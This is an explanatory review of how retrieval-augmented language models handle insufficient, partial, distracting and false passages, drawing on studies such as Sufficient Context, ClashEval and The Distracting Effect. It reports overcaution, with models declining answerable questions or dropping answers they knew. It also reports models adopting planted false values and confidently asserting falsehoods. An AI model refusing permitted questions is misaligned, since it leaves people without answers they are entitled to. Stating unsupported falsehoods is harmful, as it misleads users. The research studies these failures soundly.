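| Hard negative | Han Solo and Chewbacca lost the ship to thieves and later took it back | Nothing, though "thieves" could pass for an answer |
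| Random | Critics praised the novelist Richard Yates, but his books sold poorly | Nothing |

Some researchers use more grades of relevance. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu that has five grades, including one for partial evidence from which a reader can still infer the answer.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the top grade. A question has sufficient context if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. The definition applies to all the passages together, so several partial passages can add up to sufficient context. If one passage names Alice as Bob's mother and another says all Alice's children were born in New York, a reader can work out where Bob was born. Knowing only that Bob's mother was born in New York would not be enough. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which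 country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris, but a further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions, which come without one. But passages that are false or about the wrong subject also count as sufficient if they offer an answer of the right type. The passage about the wrong Michael Shelley, which misled GPT-3, would probably qualify.

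To label passages in large numbers, Joren and colleagues had a language model apply the definition. They compared several methods on 115 cases with human labels, many of them difficult because the passages were closely related to the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases. A string check for the reference answer, which is how recall@k is usually computed, agreed in 81%. The string check missed about a quarter of the sufficient cases, and 13% of the cases it labeled sufficient were not. The gap between the two methods is only 14 cases, but Gemini had the harder task because it wasn't given the reference answer.

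Models did better with sufficient context than without it, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In some failures, the passages contradicted the reference answer. In others, the passages contained all the facts, but the model failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. Better retrieval alone would not fix those failures.

### Right answers from insufficient passages

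The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge explains most of these correct answers. It can't explain all of them, because many remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without the context.

Some of the rest involve luck, as when a question is yes-or-no or asks which of two bands has more members. In others, the passages supplied one part of the answer and the model's memory another. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model had to know already. Models also guessed the intended meaning of ambiguous questions, or pieced an answer together from long lists. A few cases were mistakes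 by the rater or the grader. Joren and colleagues don't report how common each type was.

A system that declined every question with insufficient context would lose all these right answers. Joren and colleagues therefore treat sufficiency as one of two signals in a method for selective answering:

1. The reader rates its own answer. For open models, the system samples 20 answers and repeatedly asks the reader whether they are correct. For commercial models, where that would cost too much, it asks for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities.
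2. A smaller model reads the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the context sufficient if any chunk is.
3. A formula with fitted weights combines the two signals into the probability that the answer is wrong.
4. The system declines to answer if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

The formula is a logistic regression, which can be written as

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1c+w_2s)}}$$

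where $c$ is the reader's confidence in its answer, $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w$ come from questions with known answers. Lowering the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions and usually get a larger share of them right.

Compared with using confidence alone, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it raised accuracy by more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. It didn't improve accuracy for Gemma on Musique, a set of multi-step questions, where the model scored only 18.4% and the fitted weight $w_2$ was zero.

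### Why models decline less often with passages

When neither the passages nor its memory supplies the answer, a model should decline to answer. Adding passages made the models of 2024 less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. Gemini's drop probably also reflects how it handled a prompt with no documents, since it probably knew some of the answers.

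Newer models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models still gave plausible answers that the evidence didn't support. Claude Sonnet 4, however, declined to answer 25.9% of the questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Tests from late 2026 show the same spread, though they don't involve retrieved passages. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models questions about satellite images, including some without enough evidence for an answer. Ten models declined to answer in at least 30 of 36 runs on those questions, while Gemini 3 Flash declined in only 5. But GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of runs on a group of questions that did have answers.

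*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When the right option was present, models declined between 0% and 63% of the questions. Replacing that option with a wrong one raised the share by only about five percentage points on average, so a model's refusal rate depended far more on its general tendency to decline than on whether the right answer was available. None of these tests compares the same questions with and without passages, so they don't show whether retrieval still makes models decline less.

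### Passages that give part of the answer

A partial passage may be especially likely to lead a model to an unsupported answer because the passage is true and relevant. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested this with medical questions, such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The reference answer is familial hyperlipidemia, a specific condition, but a text may mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. Such texts are common. For 3,444 facts linking drugs to diseases, Wikipedia and PubMed's medical abstracts together named the exact disease 22.5% of the time and only its family 13.3% of the time.

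Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The wrong diseases were closely related to the right one. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Page in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the exact disease | 71.7 | 3.8 | 24.5 |
| Names only the disease family | 26.5 | 18.1 | 55.3 |
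| Names neither | 13.8 | 2.5 | 83.8 |

With the partial page, Qwen gave more right answers and more wrong ones than with the page that named neither. Two other models of similar size showed the same pattern. Whether partial evidence helps therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, and in medicine it is usually much worse.

The rows contain different questions, which could explain some of the difference. Rayeed and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each model's answers with its own closed-book answers. Unlike in Joren and colleagues' results, pages generally made these models decline more often, perhaps because declining was offered as a sixth option. But partial pages raised the refusal rate by 13.8 points less than pages that named neither the disease nor its family.

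An experiment with edited pages gives the best evidence of cause. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 pages that named the exact disease and made two versions of each, one with the disease's name replaced by that of its family and one with every sentence mentioning the disease deleted. Models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the page gave the family name than when the sentences were deleted.

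Using a 14-billion-parameter model did not solve the problem, and neither did an instruction to decline when a page names only a broad category. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found a similar limit in small models. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, telling small models to decline worked well when evidence was missing, but not when a passage stated a wrong answer.

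A better response to a partial passage is to look further. Medical databases list the members of each disease family, and once the system had the correct family, the right answer was on the list for 98.5% of the facts. Finding the right family was harder. Matching names in the text found it for 19.8% of facts, and having Qwen choose among the families on the page raised this to 30.0%. The full process found the exact disease for 26.8% of facts.

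### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Passages that don't help at all also differ in how much they mislead. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this with a score from 0 to 1. They give a reader a question $q$ and a passage $p$ that doesn't answer it, with an instruction to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the reader does anything else:

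$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{no response}\mid q,p)$$

The score takes little compute because the reader only has to process the prompt. But the score is also high when the reader answers correctly from memory instead of following the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question, since answering from memory should affect all of their scores about equally.

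They collected distracting passages through retrieval and also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds:

- **Related topic:** for a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, the passage gives the birth date of his son.
- **Hypothetical:** for a question about the traditional gift for a fifth anniversary, the passage describes couples in ancient Rome going on a hunting trip instead.
- **Negation:** the passage mentions a wrong answer but denies it, for example by calling it a common misconception.
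- **Modal statement:** the passage offers a wrong answer as a mere possibility, such as a way the pyramids may have been built.

Of the four kinds, modal statements distracted the language models most on average, and passages on related topics distracted them least. Retrieved passages could be even more distracting, but for about 48% of questions, the most distracting passage came from a method other than ordinary retrieval with reranking.

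Amiraz and colleagues tested how such passages affect a model's answers when the answer is also available, by putting one beside the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. They called passages that scored below 0.2 weak and those that scored above 0.8 hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Reader | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
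|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Falcon 3, 3 billion | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |

The seven readers tested lost about 6 to 11 points when given one hard distractor. The largest Llama lost nearly as much as the one with 8 billion parameters. But a passage's distraction score depends on the reader, and a passage that is hard for a small model may be harmless to a large one. One passage said it was a misconception that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored 0.97 for the smallest Llama and 0.04 for the largest. Fewer passages may therefore be hard distractors for a large reader in practice, even if each one still does harm.

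Across models, however, the scores were strongly correlated, so readers tend to share the same weak points.

### Why better search returns more distracting failures

Among the passages that didn't answer the question, those that retrievers ranked highest were also the most distracting. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. Reranking the top 20 passages raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant ones in the top five.

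Jin and colleagues found that irrelevant passages do more damage when they come from stronger retrievers. This is probably because a weak retriever returns passages that are obviously irrelevant, such as a page that shares only a common word with the question. A strong retriever filters those out, so the irrelevant passages it still returns look very much like answers, and that resemblance can mislead the language model too.

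Cuconasu and colleagues saw a small effect in the same direction when they compared two retrievers. A single hard negative lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8% when it came from Contriever, and to 40.7% when it came from ADORE, a retriever trained specifically to reject hard negatives.

A strong retriever puts fewer passages that fail to answer the question near the top, but each one harms the model's answer more. These comparisons cover only such passages, so they don't show that a worse retriever would be better.

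### Training on the most distracting passages

If hard distractors cause many errors, training a model on them might reduce those errors. Amiraz and colleagues trained two small Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. They compared three training sets. The first used ordinary retrieved passages, and the second used reranked ones. In the third, half the questions had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting ones. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new questions from Natural Questions.

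| Training | No relevant passage | Relevant passage present | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrieved passages | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Reranked passages | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Most distracting passages | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Training on the most distracting passages gave the best overall score, although it scored slightly worse when a relevant passage was present. On all four question sets, the 3-billion-parameter model also did best with this training. On PopQA, the larger model did about equally well with reranked passages.

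Most of the gain came from questions for which no passage was relevant, so the model must have answered them mainly from memory. This suggests that a model can learn to rely on memory when the passages are useless. The test gave no credit for declining to answer, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn when to decline.

### Hard negatives at equal length

Adding hard negatives also makes a prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the number and length of the passages fixed in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They took questions from *SQuAD* and included a 50-word extract with the answer in each prompt. In the hard version, the other 19 extracts were the ones BM25 ranked highest among those without the answer. The control version kept four of these and replaced the other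 15 with extracts that BM25 ranked far lower.

| Reader and score | Gold only | 19 hard negatives | 4 hard, 15 far-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Phi-2, token F1 | 70.4 | 45.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, token F1 | 68.3 | 38.7 | 45.5 |

Since the two longer prompts were almost the same length, the recovery must have come from the content of the passages. The share of outputs containing the reference answer also rose, by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen. All these gains were statistically significant except Qwen's gain in exact match.

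Phi-2 regained only 6 of the 28 exact-match points it had lost to the hard negatives. The test also covered just one dataset and two very small readers, and Qwen's exact-match gain disappeared with 80-word extracts. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer extracts preserve more of the text supporting the answer, so the reader confuses the extracts less.

The control version still contained four hard negatives, so the other 22 points can't be attributed to length. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found that the first few hard negatives cause most of the loss in accuracy. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one gold passage and a varying mixture of hard negatives and easier text. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss came when hard negatives rose from none to 10% of the distractors. If accuracy had fallen evenly, that step would have accounted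 for only 10% of the loss. The pattern was similar, though not always as strong, for most of the other models and question sets.

They explain it through the model's attention weights. Because these must add up to one, text that attracts attention takes it from the gold passage. If a share $p$ of the distractors are hard negatives, the gold passage receives a share of attention

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}$$

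Here $a$ is the total pull of the distractors, relative to the gold passage, if they were all easy, $b$ is their pull if they were all hard, and $c$ is the pull of the rest of the prompt. If $b$ is 50 times $a$ and both are large enough that the other terms are negligible, making 10% of the distractors hard reduces attention to the gold passage by 83%. Making the rest hard too brings the total reduction to only 98%.

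In the control version of Repantis and colleagues' test, 21% of the distractors were still hard negatives. If the same curve applies to their much shorter prompts, replacing the other 15 distractors would undo only a small part of the damage, and their result would understate the harm hard negatives do. The curve also implies that removing half the hard negatives from a long prompt helps little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mostly by shortening the prompt, unless it removed nearly all the hard negatives.

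Larger readers cope better with documents that lack the answer. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models with whole documents instead of short extracts. Each of its 270 questions has its answer in one long document. The models received that document together with two or four hard negatives, or with the same number of random documents, each 10 to 40 pages long. The random documents were hard negatives for other questions, so the two groups were similar in length and origin. The table gives the percentage of answers that a model graded as correct.

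| Added documents | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| 2 hard negatives | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| 2 random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 hard negatives | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| 4 random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

GPT-5 mini scored lower with hard negatives than with random documents, by 3.0 points with two added documents and 4.1 with four. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two-document and four-document results. Gemini's score hardly changed with either kind of document, and Grok's dropped noticeably only with four added documents. These effects are small enough that differences in prompt length may account for part of the gap between hard negatives and random documents. With two added documents, the median prompt was about 278,000 characters with hard negatives and 251,000 with random documents.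 Each model also answered each question only once per condition.

Distractors that state the same type of fact in the same form as the correct passage, as happens in collections of product sheets or company filings, may do more harm than those that only share its topic. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, asked models to find one fact among 300 short records, keeping the prompt at about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were unrelated or covered the same field but a different kind of fact. When all the records followed the same template but described different people or things, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Records about people with the same surname caused almost no errors. The samples were small, and only Claude's drop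 was statistically significant.

### Whether random passages can help

Cuconasu and colleagues found that adding random Wikipedia passages sometimes raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a surprising exception to the rule that irrelevant text doesn't help. MPT, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 21.5% with the gold passage alone and 29.3% with four random passages placed before it. Text from Reddit and strings of random words also helped. In one of the paper's examples, when the model saw only a passage about the Millennium Falcon that contained the answer, it wrongly answered "Han Solo". When random passages were placed before it, the model correctly named Lando Calrissian.

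The often-quoted gain of 35% is a relative figure. In that test, Llama 2 scored 18.7% with four retrieved passages and 25.3% with 15 random passages added. Other tests showed smaller gains or losses. With the gold passage next to the question, Llama 2 improved by at most about two points, and a single random passage lowered its score by about eight. With the gold passage at the far end of the prompt, random passages lowered scores greatly. To explain the gain, Cuconasu and colleagues speculated that, without the extra text, a model's attention might become so concentrated that its output degenerates.

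In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with nearly the same results, then changed the settings and found a simpler explanation. The original prompt demanded an answer of at most five tokens, told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and didn't use the chat format the models were trained for. The software also cut off every output after 15 tokens. Many supposed errors were therefore unfinished sentences or unnecessary refusals.

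Llama 3's scores under the original settings were misleading. It scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages. But with the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs had a blank to be filled in instead of an answer, and the random passages happened to make this failure less common.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, removed the limit of five tokens and the option to refuse, and allowed 100 tokens of output. The table compares accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

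| Reader | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, random passages no longer helped any of the five models, and most lost a point or two. The revised prompt alone raised Llama 2's score by about 20 points, far more than random passages ever had. Under a different prompt that let models say they were unsure, 14 random passages still raised Qwen2.5's score from 76.1% to 78.4%, but the other four models' scores fell.

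The original settings also affected Cuconasu and colleagues' results for hard negatives, so the drop of about 14 points they measured from a single hard negative is probably an overestimate. It is better established that hard negatives hurt answers, since Amiraz and colleagues also found this with newer models and different prompts. By contrast, GPT-5 mini stayed within two points of its baseline when Luo and colleagues gave it random documents.

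*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) also claims that some noise helps. It sorts noise into harmful and beneficial types and reports that malformed sentences, which it calls "illegal", improved accuracy the most. Mazuryk and colleagues didn't repeat those experiments, so the claim remains open. But their results suggest that if irrelevant text improves a system's performance, the developer should first check the prompt and the output limit.

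## When a passage overrides a correct memory

Reading a passage cost GPT-3 the right answer on 10% of PopQA's questions. Researchers call a disagreement between a reader's parametric knowledge and its passages a knowledge conflict, but not every lost answer comes from one. Three cases need separating:

- The reader remembers the right answer, the passage states a wrong one, and the reader follows the passage.
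- The reader remembers the right answer, the passage has no bearing on the question, and the reader drops the answer anyway.
- The passage states the right answer, the reader remembers a wrong or outdated one, and the reader keeps its memory.

Making a language model rely less on retrieved passages keeps it from adopting some of their false statements, but tends to make it ignore more passages that would correct its memory. Making it rely more on passages tends to have the opposite effect.

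### Changing one name in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, date or number, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

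They used only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage, and summarised its behaviour with the memorization ratio

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the reader gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute. A T5 reader trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it gave the original answer in up to 75%.

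Many answers matched neither the model's remembered answer nor the one in the passage. In a sample of 40 of these, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, given a passage saying that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Even when the replacement was just another name for the same person or thing, at least 15% of the answers changed to something else, so unfamiliar wording explains some of these changes.

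These readers relied on memory much more when trained on poorly retrieved passages than when trained on gold passages. Adding substituted passages to the training set cut the memorization ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions the reader had trained on. It also raised exact match on unaltered NewsQA questions, which the reader had not trained on, from 21.4% to 25.8%.

Longpre and colleagues wanted this result because they count "Germany" as a failure to read the passage, but someone asking about the First World War would consider "Taiwan" the wrong answer. Studies of knowledge conflict differ on which kind of answer they count as wrong, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

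### Coherent false passages

Substituting a wrong answer into a passage leaves details that don't fit it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage stating that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The researchers suspected that the mismatched details, more than a tendency to favor memorized answers, made such passages easy to reject.

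To test this, researchers had each model answer a question from memory and write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer, such as one describing Néma as the seat of the French government and home of the royal palace. The researchers discarded any passage that didn't support the answer it was written for, and any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. The models then chose between the remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

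The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, in percent, for different mixtures of supporting and opposing passages.

| Passages that support the memory | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |

When the models were given only opposing passages, they almost always gave up their remembered answers. Adding one supporting passage brought many of those answers back. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since evenly divided evidence should lead a model to its remembered answer about 50% of the time. GPT-4 showed this bias, and its rate reached 80% for the most popular subjects. With one passage on each side, however, ChatGPT slightly favoured the opposing one.

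PaLM 2's ratio also depended on the order of the passages. It was 38.6% when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second. The experiment included wrong memories as well as right ones, so a low ratio can mean that a model switched from a wrong answer to a right one. For example, one model gave the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal* from memory, and the opposing passage named the right one, Otto Preminger.

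### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) included both correct and false passages in *ClashEval*, because a model could do well on a test of only false passages by ignoring every passage. Their 1,294 questions cover drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, as well as years, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question comes with a text that contains the answer, which they changed by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places at three increasing levels, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

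The table shows what six readers did when only one of the two sources was right. The figures are percentages, and the remaining answers matched neither source.

| Reader | Memory right: adopted the false value | Memory right: kept it | Passage right: followed it | Passage right: kept the wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
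| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

The paper's abstract says that models override a correct memory with a passage's false value over 60% of the time, but this is true only of the two OpenAI models. The two Claude models kept a correct memory more often than they adopted the false value, while the other four adopted the false value more often. When the passage was right and the memory was wrong, all six usually followed the passage and seldom kept the wrong answer.

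The further a false value was from the reader's own answer, the less often the reader adopted it. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol was Kharkiv. When the passage gave Sevastopol, it answered Sevastopol, but when the passage gave "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol. At the same degree of alteration, Claude Opus adopted false values 30% less often than GPT-4o. The rates in the table average over all degrees of alteration, including absurd ones, so readers would probably adopt small, believable errors at higher rates.

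The reader preferred the passage somewhat less when it was more confident in its closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. For every 10 points of added probability, the reader's preference for the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject area. Even at the steepest slope, moving from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the preference by only 45 points. GPT-4 also followed passages less when the prompt allowed reasonable judgment than when it required strict adherence.

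These rates come from tests with passages that the researchers had altered on purpose, and Wu and colleagues warn that the rates aren't estimates of how often overrides happen in ordinary use.

### Fewer overrides, more uncorrected errors

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce overrides by having the model answer once with the passage and once without, then keeping the answer with the higher average token probability. The two kinds of answer have very different spreads of probability, so an improved version compares the probabilities' percentile ranks instead.

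With the improved version, GPT-4o adopted false values in about 21% of the cases where its memory was right, down from 61%. But it kept a wrong memory in about 17% of the cases where the passage was right, up from 4%. For Llama 3, that second kind of error rose from 4% to about 38%. (The published summary gives half of each figure, because it divides by both kinds of case together.)

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the passage is right when the two sources disagree. Call that share $\pi$. If answers that match neither source stay equally common, the method lowers GPT-4o's total errors only when

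$$(1-\pi)(61-21) > \pi\,(17-4)$$

which holds when $\pi$ is below about 75%. The overall accuracy reported for *ClashEval* weights the two kinds of case equally, which amounts to setting $\pi$ at 50%, so the method looks good there and raises GPT-4o from 61.5% to 75.4%. With a reliable document collection and questions about facts that have changed since training, the passage would win nearly every disagreement on its merits, and the same method would do harm.

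Adding related documents involved a similar tradeoff. When Wu and colleagues placed four of them beside an altered passage, GPT-4o adopted the false value 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%, and Claude Opus 23.7%, down from 28.7%. But when the passage was unaltered, the same four documents lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only about two points, far less than the roughly 20-point drop in how often it adopted false values.

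### Losses under ordinary retrieval

Overrides are less common in normal retrieval than in tests with planted falsehoods. In an experiment on questions about images, *CC-VQA* (2026) found that retrieval raised accuracy by 16.82% but introduced errors in 10.53% of the cases that the model had answered correctly without it.

*IRB* tests eight models and reports results separately for good and bad retrieval. When all the gold documents were in the prompt, the models kept between 88.5% and 97.4% of the answers they had known closed-book. When at least one gold document was missing, the four models that reason before answering kept 82.1% to 90.0%, while the other four kept 68.2% to 77.8%. Each model is tested on its own set of known answers, so the comparison is a little uneven, but the two groups' ranges don't overlap.

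Badly retrieved documents in *IRB* may just be unhelpful, and few are designed to contradict the correct answer. The prompt also encouraged models to admit when they didn't know, so some of the lost answers are refusals. These rates are therefore hard to compare with *ClashEval*'s, where every false passage states a specific wrong answer.

Even good documents could lead GPT-5 to wrong answers when a question rested on a false premise. Of the false-premise questions it had correctly rejected from memory, it rejected 85.2% again when given all the gold documents and got the other 14.8% wrong. The comparable loss on ordinary questions was 3.1%, though the false-premise figure comes from only a few dozen cases. A document about the subject probably makes the question look answerable.

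### Dropping an answer because of irrelevant text

Xie and colleagues also gave models only irrelevant passages, which a retriever had ranked highly but which were about other subjects. With one such passage, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer only 9.8% of the time, chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, and chose an answer suggested by the passage 18.2% of the time. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose the answer suggested by the passage 92.4% of the time. Both models had given the remembered answer without any passage and repeated it when shown supporting text. Xie and colleagues consider ChatGPT's "uncertain" responses proper because no evidence supported any answer.

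*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more demanding test, EchoQA. The test first establishes which facts a model knows. It then adds a passage that supports the fact, contradicts it, is irrelevant to it, or complements it with other information needed to answer the question. In one complementary example, the passage states that Z-man was born on earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The model has to supply the fact that the earth is spherical. Every question offers "unknown" as an option.

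In the workshop version of the same paper, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) report how often models chose "unknown" when the passages were irrelevant, as percentages for three wordings of the instruction.

| Reader | Combine the passage with your own knowledge | Use your own knowledge if needed | State your own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
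| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.6 |

The irrelevant text had not removed the knowledge, since the models went back to giving answers when the instruction changed. However, the table counts only "unknown" responses, so it doesn't show whether those answers were correct.

Passages that supplied half the answer had a similar effect. On biology questions about made-up organisms, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36.5% of the time with no passage and 59.9% with one of these passages. Accuracy also fell for most of the models, even though they had more of the information they needed. Cheng, Pan and colleagues read 200 responses and found that the passage made the models less likely to reason further, such as by inferring an organism's properties from its name.

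Another experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake hesitation for an override. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) supplied three passages with each of 100 questions from *TruthfulQA*, a test about common misconceptions. Some passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 wrote the misleading ones. The table gives the loss rate in percent.

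| Misleading passages, out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly without passages. It missed 28 of those when given clean passages and 42 when given entirely misleading ones. The clean passages contained no planted falsehoods, yet they led to two-thirds as many losses as the misleading ones. Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages, which an automatic search selected, were sometimes noisy or incomplete.

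Most of GPT-4o's 28 wrong answers with clean passages were hedged. Yigit-Sert scored the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 for hedged language to 2 for firm assertion, and GPT-4o's average was 1.607 points higher with misleading passages than with clean ones. Because the scale ends at 2, the clean average can't have exceeded about 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 answers must have scored 0. With misleading passages, GPT-4o firmly asserted falsehoods, such as that the human brain has 97 billion neurons instead of 86 billion. The sample is small and one person labelled it, but the two conditions evidently produce different kinds of error.

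### An instruction to use only the passages

Many deployed systems instruct the reader model to answer only from the supplied documents. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured how much such an instruction hurts answers. The reader, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received three passages per question and was instructed to reply "Not enough information" if they lacked the answer. Each condition had 147 runs.

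| Condition | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, answer from memory | 83.7 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Clean retrieved passages | 77.6 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The reader scored about six points higher without passages than with clean retrieval. For example, it could answer from memory that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it declined to answer when the search did not return a passage that mentioned this. With irrelevant passages, it declined in all 147 runs.

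The reader did what the prompt told it to do, so whether this counts as failure depends on what the operator wanted. A company that wants answers from its own manuals would want the model to decline rather than improvise when the manuals don't cover a question. Fasolino interprets the result to mean that, under such an instruction, the passages replace the model's knowledge instead of competing with it.

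Clean retrieval reduced correct and wrong answers by 6.1 points each. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good, the reader therefore does better with passages than without them.

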